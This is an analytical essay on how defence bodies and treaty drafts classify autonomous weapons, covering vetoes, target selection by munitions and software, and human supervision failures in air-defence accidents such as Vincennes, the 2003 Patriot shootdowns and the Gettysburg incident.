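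The US Army's label depends on the person's role at the start of the attack. DefenseScoop's *Army requesting more than $120M for LASSO kamikaze drones in fiscal 2025* quotes budget documents that describe a planned family of small attack drones as "semi-autonomous (human-in-the-loop)". Under the directive, the drones would still be semi-autonomous without their abort function.

### Should a veto count?

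One argument for counting a veto when classifying a weapon is that an operator who watches an attack and could stop it, but lets it go ahead, has allowed it and can answer for it. This assumes that failing to stop an attack amounts to deciding on it. That assumption is reasonable for an operator with 32 seconds and a clear picture, but unfair to one with 4 seconds for each of eight targets, who would be blamed despite having little chance to prevent anything. To settle a particular case, investigators would need to know what was on the screen, for how long, and whether the link was working.

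Even when a commander is responsible for what a weapon does, the weapon may still be autonomous. A commander who orders soldiers to lay a minefield is responsible for it, although nobody approves each explosion.

A more practical argument is that a veto lets people correct the machine's mistakes. Its strength depends on how many mistakes operators catch. The best evidence would come from comparing wrongful attacks by the same weapon, in similar conditions, with and without a veto. The comparison would also have to count attacks that the army would not have tried without the veto.

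DefenseScoop (2026) quotes US Army documents that praise a soldier's ability to abort an attack when, for example, an enemy uses human shields. The same sentence praises the ability to attack targets that the Army would previously have ruled out because other munitions risked more collateral damage. The Army may be able to attack these targets partly because the explosion is smaller. But suppose an army makes 100 attacks that it used to refuse, civilians enter the area in 20 of them, and operators abort 16 of those in time. The abort function has worked 80% of the time, but there are still four attacks on civilians that would not have happened before. The army may also have avoided using a larger bomb elsewhere, so the total harm to civilians could rise or fall.

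The main argument against counting a veto is that the machine has already selected the target by the time the operator can intervene. This argument rests on the assumption that a weapon's class should record who chooses the target, whatever happens next. Test results cannot prove or disprove that assumption, because it depends on what the classification is for. The assumption suits the Pentagon, which wants senior officials to examine software that picks targets before anyone uses it, even if an operator can stop the weapon. It suits China less well, because whether people can control a machine is clearly relevant to a ban on machines beyond human control.

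The difficulty with this argument is that in an approval system, the machine often proposes the target too, and the operator only agrees. An operator who approves every proposal gets the same results as one who never uses a veto. If classification depends on the machine's earlier choice, it is not obvious why a quick press of "approve" should change the weapon's class.

The best reply is that when an operator must approve an attack, the machine's choice remains a proposal until someone acts, whereas when the operator can only veto it, the attack goes ahead by default. How much this matters depends on how often operators fail to respond and how often links fail, both of which can be measured. Links fail often enough that designers plan for it. Just Security describes the V2U, a Russian loitering munition reported by Ukrainian intelligence in 2025, which can operate where jamming blocks radio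 control and can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator.

A veto seems more useful as a condition on how armies may use a weapon than as a test of its class. Rules could require that the operator have a minimum number of seconds to veto a strike and a picture of the target, and that the weapon hold fire when it loses contact. If China wrote the same conditions into its definition, so that only a working veto counted, a munition could be outside the class at launch and enter it in flight when the enemy switched on a jammer.

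## Who selects the target when a person names a group, an area or a task?

An operator may approve an attack on one tank, on a column of tanks, or on any tanks that appear in a valley that afternoon. The definitions do not count all three approvals as selecting a target. The Pentagon counts the first two. The ICRC's definition is harder to reconcile with the second, because a sensor determines which tank in the column the weapon hits.

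### One object

During the Second World War, German submarines fired a homing torpedo called the Wren. As Scharre and Horowitz describe it, the crew found an enemy ship and aimed at it. The torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, and two underwater microphones then steered it towards the noise of the propellers. This mechanism could not distinguish the chosen ship from any other. The crew still selected the target because the torpedo had little time or room to find a different one.

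The American HARM missile, which homes in on radars, depends on the same constraint. It flies up to 90 km at more than 1,200 km/h, so it stays in the air for about four and a half minutes. If a pilot fired it without knowing of a particular radar, it would probably run out of fuel before it found one. Because the pilot has named a particular radar and the missile only steers towards it, the Pentagon would class the missile as semi-autonomous and the Geneva text would exclude it. It is probably outside the ICRC's class too, because it locks on to a pre-defined target.

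A person can name one object as the target without knowing much about it. In an interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz pointed out that nobody supervises a missile of this kind after launch, and that the radar might be on top of a school or a hospital.

### A group in a small area

A sensor-fuzed weapon can attack several armoured vehicles at once. The user specifies the group, and an aircraft or gun delivers a container over it. The container releases smaller munitions, each of which uses its own sensors to find and select a vehicle to attack. The SMArt 155 artillery shell carries two such submunitions, and Army Recognition, relaying the company's description, calls them "autonomous".

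The Pentagon classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous as long as a person selected the particular group of targets, and the Geneva exception for a specific group of targets leads to the same result. The ICRC, however, lists sensor-fuzed munitions as autonomous weapons whether or not a person selected the group.

Scharre and Horowitz defend the Pentagon's side by arguing that the weapon's flight is extremely short and it cannot search an area several kilometres across, so a crew that did not know of a specific group of tanks would waste it. This assumes that a sensible army would avoid such waste, which is more convincing for an expensive munition than for a cheap one. An army with plenty of shells might fire them at a crossroads that enemy convoys often use, without having seen a convoy. The submunitions would attack whatever armoured vehicles were there, even though nobody had selected a specific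 group.

The British missile Brimstone can be used in several of these ways. The Royal Air Force, quoted by Think Defence, describes two modes. In direct mode, the pilot selects the target with a sight on the aircraft. In indirect mode, the aircraft fires at targets it cannot see. According to a missile profile by CSIS, a Washington think tank, the missile then searches a pre-programmed "kill box" for vehicles, using radar images and recognition software.

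*The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006) lists the settings for a search: the target's position, the points where the search starts and stops, the distance at which the missile destroys itself, and the attack mode. In a "column attack", the aircraft fires three or six missiles, and each takes a target according to its place in the line. Under that rule, a missile that failed to detect the lead vehicle would miscount and hit a vehicle meant for another missile. In an "area attack", up to 12 missiles search different patches of ground around the target position.

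Under the Pentagon's definitions, Brimstone in this mode would be semi-autonomous if planners knew of a particular column, and autonomous if they only expected some armour in the box. The settings could be identical in both cases, so an inspector would have to find out what the planners knew.

Mulholland reports that 21 of 22 Brimstone missiles hit in trials in 2005. This is good evidence that the missile can find and hit armoured vehicles, but the briefing gives no figure for how often it would attack a bus or a lorry. Brimstone does not always have to make that distinction on its own. According to the maker's brochure, MBDA's *Brimstone* (2018), it can also follow a laser spot, and it has an operator-in-the-loop capability "to meet restrictive rules of engagement".

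### One ship in a fleet

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) is an American weapon that aircraft launch at a warship, which may be sailing with others. NAVAIR's *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)*, a US Navy page, describes "semi-autonomous guidance algorithms" that pinpoint a specific target from fairly imprecise information about its position. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, says that in a 2013 test the missile followed a planned route for about half the distance, then switched to autonomous guidance and hit an uncrewed ship. Defense Media Network describes a test in which the missile detected three target ships by their radio emissions, identified the desired one and began the attack by itself.

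When the crew names a particular ship, the missile has to recognise it, which the Pentagon allows a semi-autonomous weapon to do. If the crew asked for any cruiser in the fleet, the same software would select the target.

Recognizing the target gets harder as the crew's information gets older. If a ship sails at speed v for a time t after someone last saw it, it could be anywhere in a circle of area π(vt)². Suppose the ship travels at 30 miles an hour and the missile at 500. Over 250 miles, the flight takes half an hour and the circle covers about 700 square miles. Over 1,000 miles, it takes two hours and the circle covers about 11,300 square miles. Quadrupling the range multiplies the area by sixteen, so more ships that resemble the target could be inside it.

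Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy asks Lockheed Martin for artificial intelligence (AI) to double the range* reports a range of nearly 1,000 miles for the newest version, the C-3, compared with 200 to 300 for the C-1. The C-3 also adds machine learning to tell targets apart and coordinate attacks. Someone could shrink the circle by sending the missile an update in flight. But DARPA's *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile* lists less dependence on other platforms and network links among the weapon's advantages, so its users must be able to rely on the original choice for longer.

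### Any radar over a wide area

Like HARM, the Israeli Harpy attacks radars. Scharre and Horowitz note that the sensor on such a munition need not be more sophisticated than a homing missile's. The Harpy differs mainly in how long it can search. With a range of 500 km and a top speed of 185 km/h, it can fly for at least 2.7 hours, about 36 times as long as HARM. Its user specifies an area and a kind of radar, and the drone attacks the first match it finds. It would count as autonomous under the definitions of the Pentagon, the ICRC and the Geneva text.

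Scharre (CNAS, 2014) found it curious that the Harpy was the only weapon of its kind in use, because the technology was not especially advanced. Image recognition has since widened the range of possible targets. Horowitz described to Schneider a munition that flies to an area and checks images one after another until its software finds a Russian tank.

A sea mine can produce a similar result from a fixed position. When a ship passes an encapsulated torpedo mine, the mine releases a torpedo that tracks and attacks a nearby target. Scharre and Horowitz consider this mine closer to a loitering munition than to an ordinary mine, because the torpedo leaves the place its users chose. The Pentagon's directive excludes mines, so it may not cover this one.

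| Weapon | What a person specifies | What the machine settles | Time or area | Pentagon | ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | One radar | The path to it | About 4.5 minutes | Semi-autonomous | Probably not autonomous |
| Sensor-fuzed munition | A group of vehicles | Which vehicle each submunition hits | Very short flight, small area | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
| Brimstone, indirect mode | A box, sometimes with a known group in it | Which vehicles to hit | Between set start and stop points | Semi-autonomous only against a known group | Probably autonomous |
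| LRASM | One ship | Which of the ships it detects is the right one | Up to nearly 1,000 miles | Semi-autonomous | Unclear |
| Harpy | An area and a kind of radar | Which radar to hit | At least 2.7 hours | Autonomous | Autonomous |

The Geneva text would generally exclude the weapons here that the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous and include the others. China's definition would probably cover none of them, because none is known to learn beyond what people expect.

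None of the definitions sets a specific duration or area beyond which a homing missile becomes a searching weapon. Area and time matter to the Pentagon's classification mainly as evidence of whether a person could have known which target the weapon would find. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, gives them more weight in *Increasing Complexity* (2023). It argues that mobile weapons make it harder for operators to predict where and when an attack will happen, and that a treaty should therefore limit both duration and area.

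### A tank formation that scatters

A group can also change after someone has selected it. Just Security describes Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine used quadcopter drones against airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. Operators picked the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could still identify and rank targets if they lost the radio signal. Parked aircraft are unlikely to move in the last moments of an attack, so the group a drone found was probably the one its operator had picked.

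Tanks are a harder case. In the same article, Noah Tan imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have split up to find cover. Tan is unsure whether the swarm may then search the area for individual tanks from the formation, and thinks this would arguably break the chain of human judgment.

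At 30 km/h, a tank could drive 10 km in those 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres, even without counting the swarm's flight time. Suppose the formation had six tanks, and four other tanks are in the circle. Whether the brigade's selection still holds depends on how the swarm matches the tanks it finds to the tanks the brigade chose.

- If a reconnaissance drone has followed each of the six tanks since the commander chose them, the selection still holds. The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon track its targets.
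- If nobody followed them, software might recognise each tank by some unique signature. Scharre and Horowitz thought in 2015 that this might become possible. The selection would then be as good as the recognition.
- If the software can recognise only the model of tank, it cannot tell the original six from the other four. The commander has in effect ordered an attack on a type of tank within an area, and the swarm is working as an autonomous weapon.

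The commander's judgement about civilians may become outdated before the selection of targets does. The other four tanks may well be lawful targets, but the original six were on an open road when the commander approved the attack, and they may now be seeking cover in a village. Perfect tracking would keep the swarm semi-autonomous, but it would not reveal whether a family was sheltering next to one of the tanks.

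The directive's rule on engagements that overrun their intended time or area would work well if the commander had limited the search to 1 km around the road, because most of the tanks would be gone. If the commander had allowed 10 km, the swarm could keep hunting. Scharre takes the rule to exclude weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography", which still permits weapons with very wide limits.

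Scharre calls the definition of a specific target group the revised directive's most significant clarification. But neither the definition nor the Geneva understanding specifies when a group that has broken up stops being a group. Tan wants the Pentagon to expand the definition to cover such cases. One option would be for the person's selection to lapse once the weapon can recognize only a type of target, not the particular group selected. Some swarms would then have to ask for new instructions or return without attacking. If the enemy was jamming their links, they would have to return.

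### Bombs that share out the targets

Between December 2020 and May 2021, the US Air Force tested bombs that exchange data in flight and divide targets among themselves. The programme, Golden Horde, fitted Small Diameter Bombs with a radio, a processor and a seeker that detects GPS jammers. Before the flight, a mission planner loaded rules of engagement that specified what the bombs could do and what should happen if they found no acceptable option. The bombs also carried a "playbook" of coordinated behaviours that they could switch on when preset conditions arose.

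| Test | Bombs | What the network did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2020 | 2 | Detected a GPS jammer, ranked it below other targets and identified the two with the highest priority | Both bombs missed those targets and hit a preset fail-safe point |
| 19 February 2021 | 4 | Identified a "pop-up" target and assigned bombs to several targets | The bombs hit the targets at coordinated times |
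| 25 May 2021 | 6 | Accepted a new high-priority target from a ground station | The bombs hit every planned target, including one that two bombs struck together |

The programme's managers call the bombs semi-autonomous but have given two different reasons. The Air Force Research Laboratory's fact sheet *Golden Horde Colosseum* says they will engage only targets or specific target groups that a human operator selected during mission planning, which is the directive's criterion. The laboratory's news release on the first test, *AFRL demonstrates first-ever collaborative weapon technologies*, says instead that they are semi-autonomous because they obey preset rules and use only approved plays. That is not enough to make them semi-autonomous, because a Harpy also obeys preset rules. Aerospace Testing International described the same bombs as "collectively and autonomously selecting a target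 after deployment", which would make them autonomous.

The classification depends on what the planner entered. If the planner entered ten specific targets and the bombs chose four of them, a person selected all ten and the bombs only ranked them, which the directive allows. If the planner entered an order of preference among kinds of target, such as radars before jammers, the bombs selected the targets.

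The published accounts mostly support the official label. Eglin Air Force Base's *Golden Horde completes final test flight* reports that the bombs struck "each planned target" in the third test. But the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration* does not specify whether planners had listed the second test's pop-up target beforehand. If they had listed only its type, and a bomb attacked it, that attack would have been autonomous under the directive.

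In the first test, a limit that people had set in advance held even though the guidance failed. Someone had loaded the wrong software, so the target positions that the network worked out never reached the bombs' navigation system, and the bombs flew to a fail-safe point chosen before launch. In a war, this limit would protect civilians only if that point was still empty when the bombs arrived.

Three tests on military ranges cannot show how often such a network would choose the wrong target. The Air Force did not move straight to fielding one. Defense News' *US Air Force completes tests of swarming munitions* quotes General Arnold Bunch as saying in June 2021 that the technology was "not moving into a program of record", and the laboratory turned to simulations.

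### When none of the munitions selects the target

In the third Golden Horde test, a ground station sent the bombs a message directing them to attack a new target, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021). The bombs remained semi-autonomous if a person on the ground chose that target. They would have behaved the same way if software had chosen it and sent the message, but then no person would have selected the target.

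Suppose an army builds a network of three parts and lets it run without anyone approving targets. None of the parts, on its own, looks like an autonomous weapon.

| Part | What it does | Treatment under the directive if considered alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance drone | Detects a vehicle and reports its position | Outside, as an unarmed platform |
| Tasking software | Matches the vehicle with a target profile and picks the nearest munition | Outside, as a system that is not a weapon |
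| Munition | Flies to the position it receives | Not autonomous, because it selects nothing |

The network as a whole selects and attacks a target without a person, so it meets the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system. The definition doesn't need to change if all three parts are treated as one weapon system, as Scharre and Horowitz do. The Geneva wording about components "operating together" also seems to fit this reading. But Tan warns that a mesh of interconnected platforms will strain any policy that assesses autonomy in a single weapon.

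### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose that the Pentagon explicitly define an autonomous weapon system as "any agent" that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is software that commands one. They want the United States to develop this software faster while bringing it under the directive's rules for testing and accountability.

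Bondar and Mande's main example is Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management software. It began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in the Donbas. Developers later added functions such as friend-or-foe identification, live video with AI analysis, secure messaging and a way to keep drones out of each other's path. Delta takes data from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors, allied intelligence and reports that civilians send through chatbots. Ukraine uses about 400 types of drone, and Bondar and Mande argue that it could not manage them all without a shared software layer.

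Delta is good evidence that software can become central to how an army fights, but much weaker evidence that software already selects targets by itself. Bondar and Mande report that a typical strike with a single small drone takes three to six people, including a commander who decides on the attack. They expect software to select and engage targets without an operator "soon". Delta as they describe it would not be an autonomous weapon under their proposed definition.

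A critic could object that the proposal would cover planning tools whose users still make the decisions. One sentence in the paper would extend the directive to any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which could include a map, a translation program or a system that schedules fuel deliveries. Horowitz, by contrast, wants to keep autonomous weapons and decision-support tools apart. He told Schneider that he worries more about senior commanders who trust such tools too much than about rogue drone swarms, but he treats that overtrust as a separate problem with its own remedies, such as training and procedures.

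The objection is also practical. The directive requires a new senior review when a modified autonomous weapon has substantially different algorithms or intended targets. Delta grew one application at a time as soldiers asked for new functions. If every such tool counted as an autonomous weapon, a major update might have to pass both stages of that review. Reviewing hundreds of harmless updates would leave less time for dangerous ones.

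Bondar and Mande can reply that their definition is narrower than that sentence. It keeps the directive's condition that no further human intervention is necessary, so it excludes a program that recommends a target to a commander who then decides. A reviewer could ask whether the software's output can reach a munition as an order to attack without a person selecting the target. By this test, software that sends positions directly to munitions would fall within the definition, but a map or a program that suggests targets to a drone pilot would not. This reply seems sufficient if the Pentagon adopts the definition and drops the broader sentence, although it does not address a commander who approves every suggestion without looking.

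Horowitz gives another reason to look at the munition itself. He told Schneider that a system that runs only in the cloud can hardly power an autonomous weapon, because effective autonomous weapons generally won't have data links. This is plausible for a drone built to operate under heavy jamming, but less so for networked munitions, since the Golden Horde bombs received a new target by radio in mid-flight. Software far from the battlefield can select the target as long as such a link works.

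Under the narrower definition, Delta's map and messages would stay outside the class, but a tasking function would be included once an army let that function send targets directly to drones. Reviewers might miss the change, because it could be a single setting in software that soldiers already used.

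## Do operators use the power to stop a weapon?

A veto prevents a wrongful attack only if the operator notices the mistake and acts in time. The best evidence on how well people do this comes from air defence, where crews have supervised automatic firing for decades and official inquiries have explained several serious errors. In most of those errors, someone fired, or ordered others to fire, after misreading the system's data or trusting it too much, rather than failing to stop a weapon that was firing by itself.

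### What the crews of Aegis and Patriot do

Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, links a radar, computers and missile launchers. Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes four settings, three of which require a crew member's approval before the ship launches a missile. In manual, people direct each engagement themselves, and the two intermediate settings automate more of the preparation. The fourth setting, Auto-Special, gives the crew a veto instead. The ship fires at anything that meets conditions the captain has approved beforehand, unless someone stops it.

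Patriot is the US Army's ground-based defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles. MIT Technology Review explains that its computers show operators their conclusions as symbols on a screen, rather than pictures, and that the system exchanges coded "identify: friend or foe" (IFF) signals with friendly planes. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, in which Patriot fires only if the operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless the operator halts it. In both modes, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

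John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot on and off since the late 1970s. His main criticism is that the automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, giving operators few points at which to influence the computer's decisions. Engineers adapted the mode from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the air is more crowded and a computer is more likely to misidentify an object. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came too fast for a person to manage each step.

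### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus airliner, over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew reported the airliner as an F-14 fighter descending towards them.

The Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had tracked the airliner correctly. The recorded data showed the plane climbing and transmitting a civilian code. An operator had reported a military code, probably because his equipment was still querying the area around the airport, where a military aircraft was replying. Others called out a falling altitude while the system recorded a rising one. The investigators thought stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how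 the crew read the data.

Captain Will Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. That is a long time for missile defence, but he was in the middle of a gun battle. He gave the order himself, so his mistake was approving an attack rather than failing to veto one. The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, was following the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat, so the mistake was avoidable. An automatic system acting on the recorded data might have held fire, depending on the conditions the captain had set.

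### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a battery's computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They queried the jet's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, got no reply and fired. The rules of engagement allowed this as self-defence.

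Several protections had failed at once. The Tornado's IFF had a fault its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were based on missiles from all over the world instead of the threat from Iraq, so they were broad enough to include a jet coming in to land.

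The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Waiting would have saved two lives, but the crew had learned to engage early, and a real missile would have hit them while they waited. The inquiry's summary calls the battery's operation "autonomous", meaning that the battery had no direct link to headquarters, not that the machine fired by itself. The summary does not name the engagement mode, but it describes a crew deciding to launch, which fits an approval rule.

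To get a second look at targets before firing, commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, by Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker, searching for a ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

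The standby order in effect added an approval step to a veto system. The step failed because the officer did not realise, or had forgotten, that readying the launchers amounted to approval.

Accounts differ on how far the soldiers were to blame. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that a military investigation found they had violated standard launch procedures, though the public summary gave no details. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers this judgment hindsight and writes that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Both could be true, since soldiers can break a written procedure while following their training.

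In a third incident, the pilot of an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy missile site. Nobody was hurt. The pilot made the same kind of mistake as the Patriot crews but, unlike them, was not supervising an automatic defence.

### Trained to trust the system

The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and judged its missile defence "a substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. The board was much more critical of how crews used the system. Patriot operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That would have suited a heavy missile attack, but the nine missiles arrived among some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft.

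With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a very low error rate can produce a high share of mistaken engagements. Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights. But it fired at only nine real missiles, so two of its eleven engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. With the same number of missiles and flights, keeping that share to 1% would have meant shooting down no more than one friendly aircraft in about 450,000 flights. The share was even higher for targets classified as anti-radiation missiles, because all nine real missiles were ballistic and the only such target Patriot engaged was the Tornado.

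The board recommended fixing the IFF system, sharing information better between air defences, and giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It therefore concluded that the Army had equipped and trained operators badly, not that people were useless as supervisors.

Hawley warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that the Army was heading for trouble with the automatic mode, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. After the Gulf War, he writes, the Army reduced its crews' experience and training. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) partly supports this. It says that officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of other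 aircraft "have atrophied".

Keeping even a well-trained crew alert is difficult. After the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane asked Hawley's laboratory how to do so through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley answered that people are poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and that they need time to work out what is happening when something goes wrong. He calls an automated weapon with a badly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system", and says officials have treated the legal requirement for "positive human control" as met by little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

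Hawley was right early, so he may be inclined to see the accidents as proof of his argument, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised the way crews were trained to trust the system. His evidence is strongest on Patriot and weaker on whether better training could make supervision reliable, because by his account the Army never really tried it. Crews learned to question the system's classifications, and the Army added oversight to the chain of command. But training did not get much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became expert. In 2017 he reported that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

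Requiring more approval also created a risk that units would fire too late. After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get authorisation, and that it was lucky no more came.

### The cruiser Gettysburg in 2024

The Navy repeated several of these mistakes two decades later. On 22 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The strike group was under attack from the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, and the ship had misidentified the first jet as one of their anti-ship missiles. The jet's two crew members ejected and survived.

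The captain decided to fire. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that Navy investigators found his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him. They also blamed the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes repeated failures of the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system and of the data link that shares aircraft positions. The sailors on duty did not know that the IFF was not working, so they could not tell that a missing friendly reply was not evidence that an aircraft was hostile.

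The strike group also failed to stop firing. Gettysburg launched its two missiles within about a minute. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* reports that a voice on the radio called, "Stop shooting at us," but the strike group's watch officer gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. TWZ reports that other calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. An earlier order might not have saved the first jet, but the ship could have fired more missiles, since it had already targeted a third aircraft.

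U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the accident to insufficient joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not challenge a doubtful decision firmly enough. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only 7 of the previous 45 days. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. The IFF software fault also affected other ships. These changes support the view that supervision can improve, but they came after the accident, as the improvements to Patriot did.

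There have been further shootdowns in the 2026 war with Iran, but little is public about their causes. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports that the United States lost an F-16 on 4 December, and that Central Command's preliminary assessment attributes the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. The pilot survived, and a full investigation is under way. Neither report gives the firing mode or indicates whether anyone tried to stop the attack, so these cases do not yet help to show whether a veto works.

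### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. In 2004 Mary Cummings described an experiment on redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, people using a more automated version of the software made less accurate decisions.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after seeing advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to defer to it too readily, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers are similar, a short introduction to an AI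 system could make them worse supervisors than no introduction. But the participants were members of the public, and they were not in any danger during the task.

In 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested how a robot's advice affects simulated decisions to kill. In two experiments, with 135 students and 423 people online, participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall which was which and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave an opinion that was in fact random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance. This is good evidence that people who are uncertain will follow a machine's confident advice even when it is baseless. It is weaker evidence about experienced crews, who have some idea of how often their system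 is right.

Operators are sometimes right to defer to a machine. Suppose a system classifies 95% of aircraft correctly and an operator working alone classifies 70% correctly. If the operator overruled the system at every disagreement, accuracy would fall from 95% to 70%. A veto improves on the machine only if the operator can tell which disagreements to act on, which usually requires information the machine lacks, such as a flight schedule or a radio call from the pilot. The operators who shot down the Tornado had almost no such information. This is a reason to give operators better information, and it also suggests that adding a person who sees only the machine's icons will achieve little.

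In the experiments by Horowitz and Kahn and by Holbrook's team, people formed an opinion before they saw any advice. A supervisor with a real veto usually sees the machine's classification first and has to find a reason to doubt it, often in seconds, so these results may understate the problem.

### Is supervision only nominal?

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that decades of automation in air defence have left operators with a minimal role in specific targeting decisions. In their view, an operator needs to understand how the system produces its output, know enough about the surrounding situation, and have the time and ability to question that output. Their cases include the Patriot shootdowns and the downing of three airliners: Iran Air 655, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014, and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020.

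The crews in the accidents with published inquiries lacked one or more of these things, but the accidents were not all of the same type.

| Incident | Who or what fired | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | The captain gave the order | The crew misread correct data |
| Tornado, 2003 | The crew launched | The computer took a jet for a missile |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Patriot, in automatic mode | Interference created a false missile |
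| Patriot battery, 2003 | The F-16's pilot | The pilot mistook a friendly battery for an enemy one |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | The captain gave the order | The crew trusted faulty identification systems |

Only the F/A-18 lost in 2003 was clearly shot down by a weapon operating under a veto rule. In the other cases a person approved or took the shot. The record therefore supports Bode and Watts's broader claim, that a human decision can be meaningless, better than the narrower claim that people fail to use a veto. It is also evidence against treating approval as a reliable safeguard. If the captain of the Gettysburg approved a shot at his own side because he believed his screens, requiring his approval did little to check what they showed.

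Defenders of these weapons can point out that people make the same mistakes without automation. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which he authorised an attack on the wrong position after radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team had all pointed to it. Two of his own soldiers were wounded. Ramos thinks an AI system might have flagged contradictions in his information. But he also thinks ground combat needs human judgment, while autonomous weapons may work in "structured airspace" or on the open ocean. Over Iraq, however, the airspace was full of friendly aircraft, and its structure broke down when an IFF set failed, so his distinction applies better to empty seas than to air defence in general.

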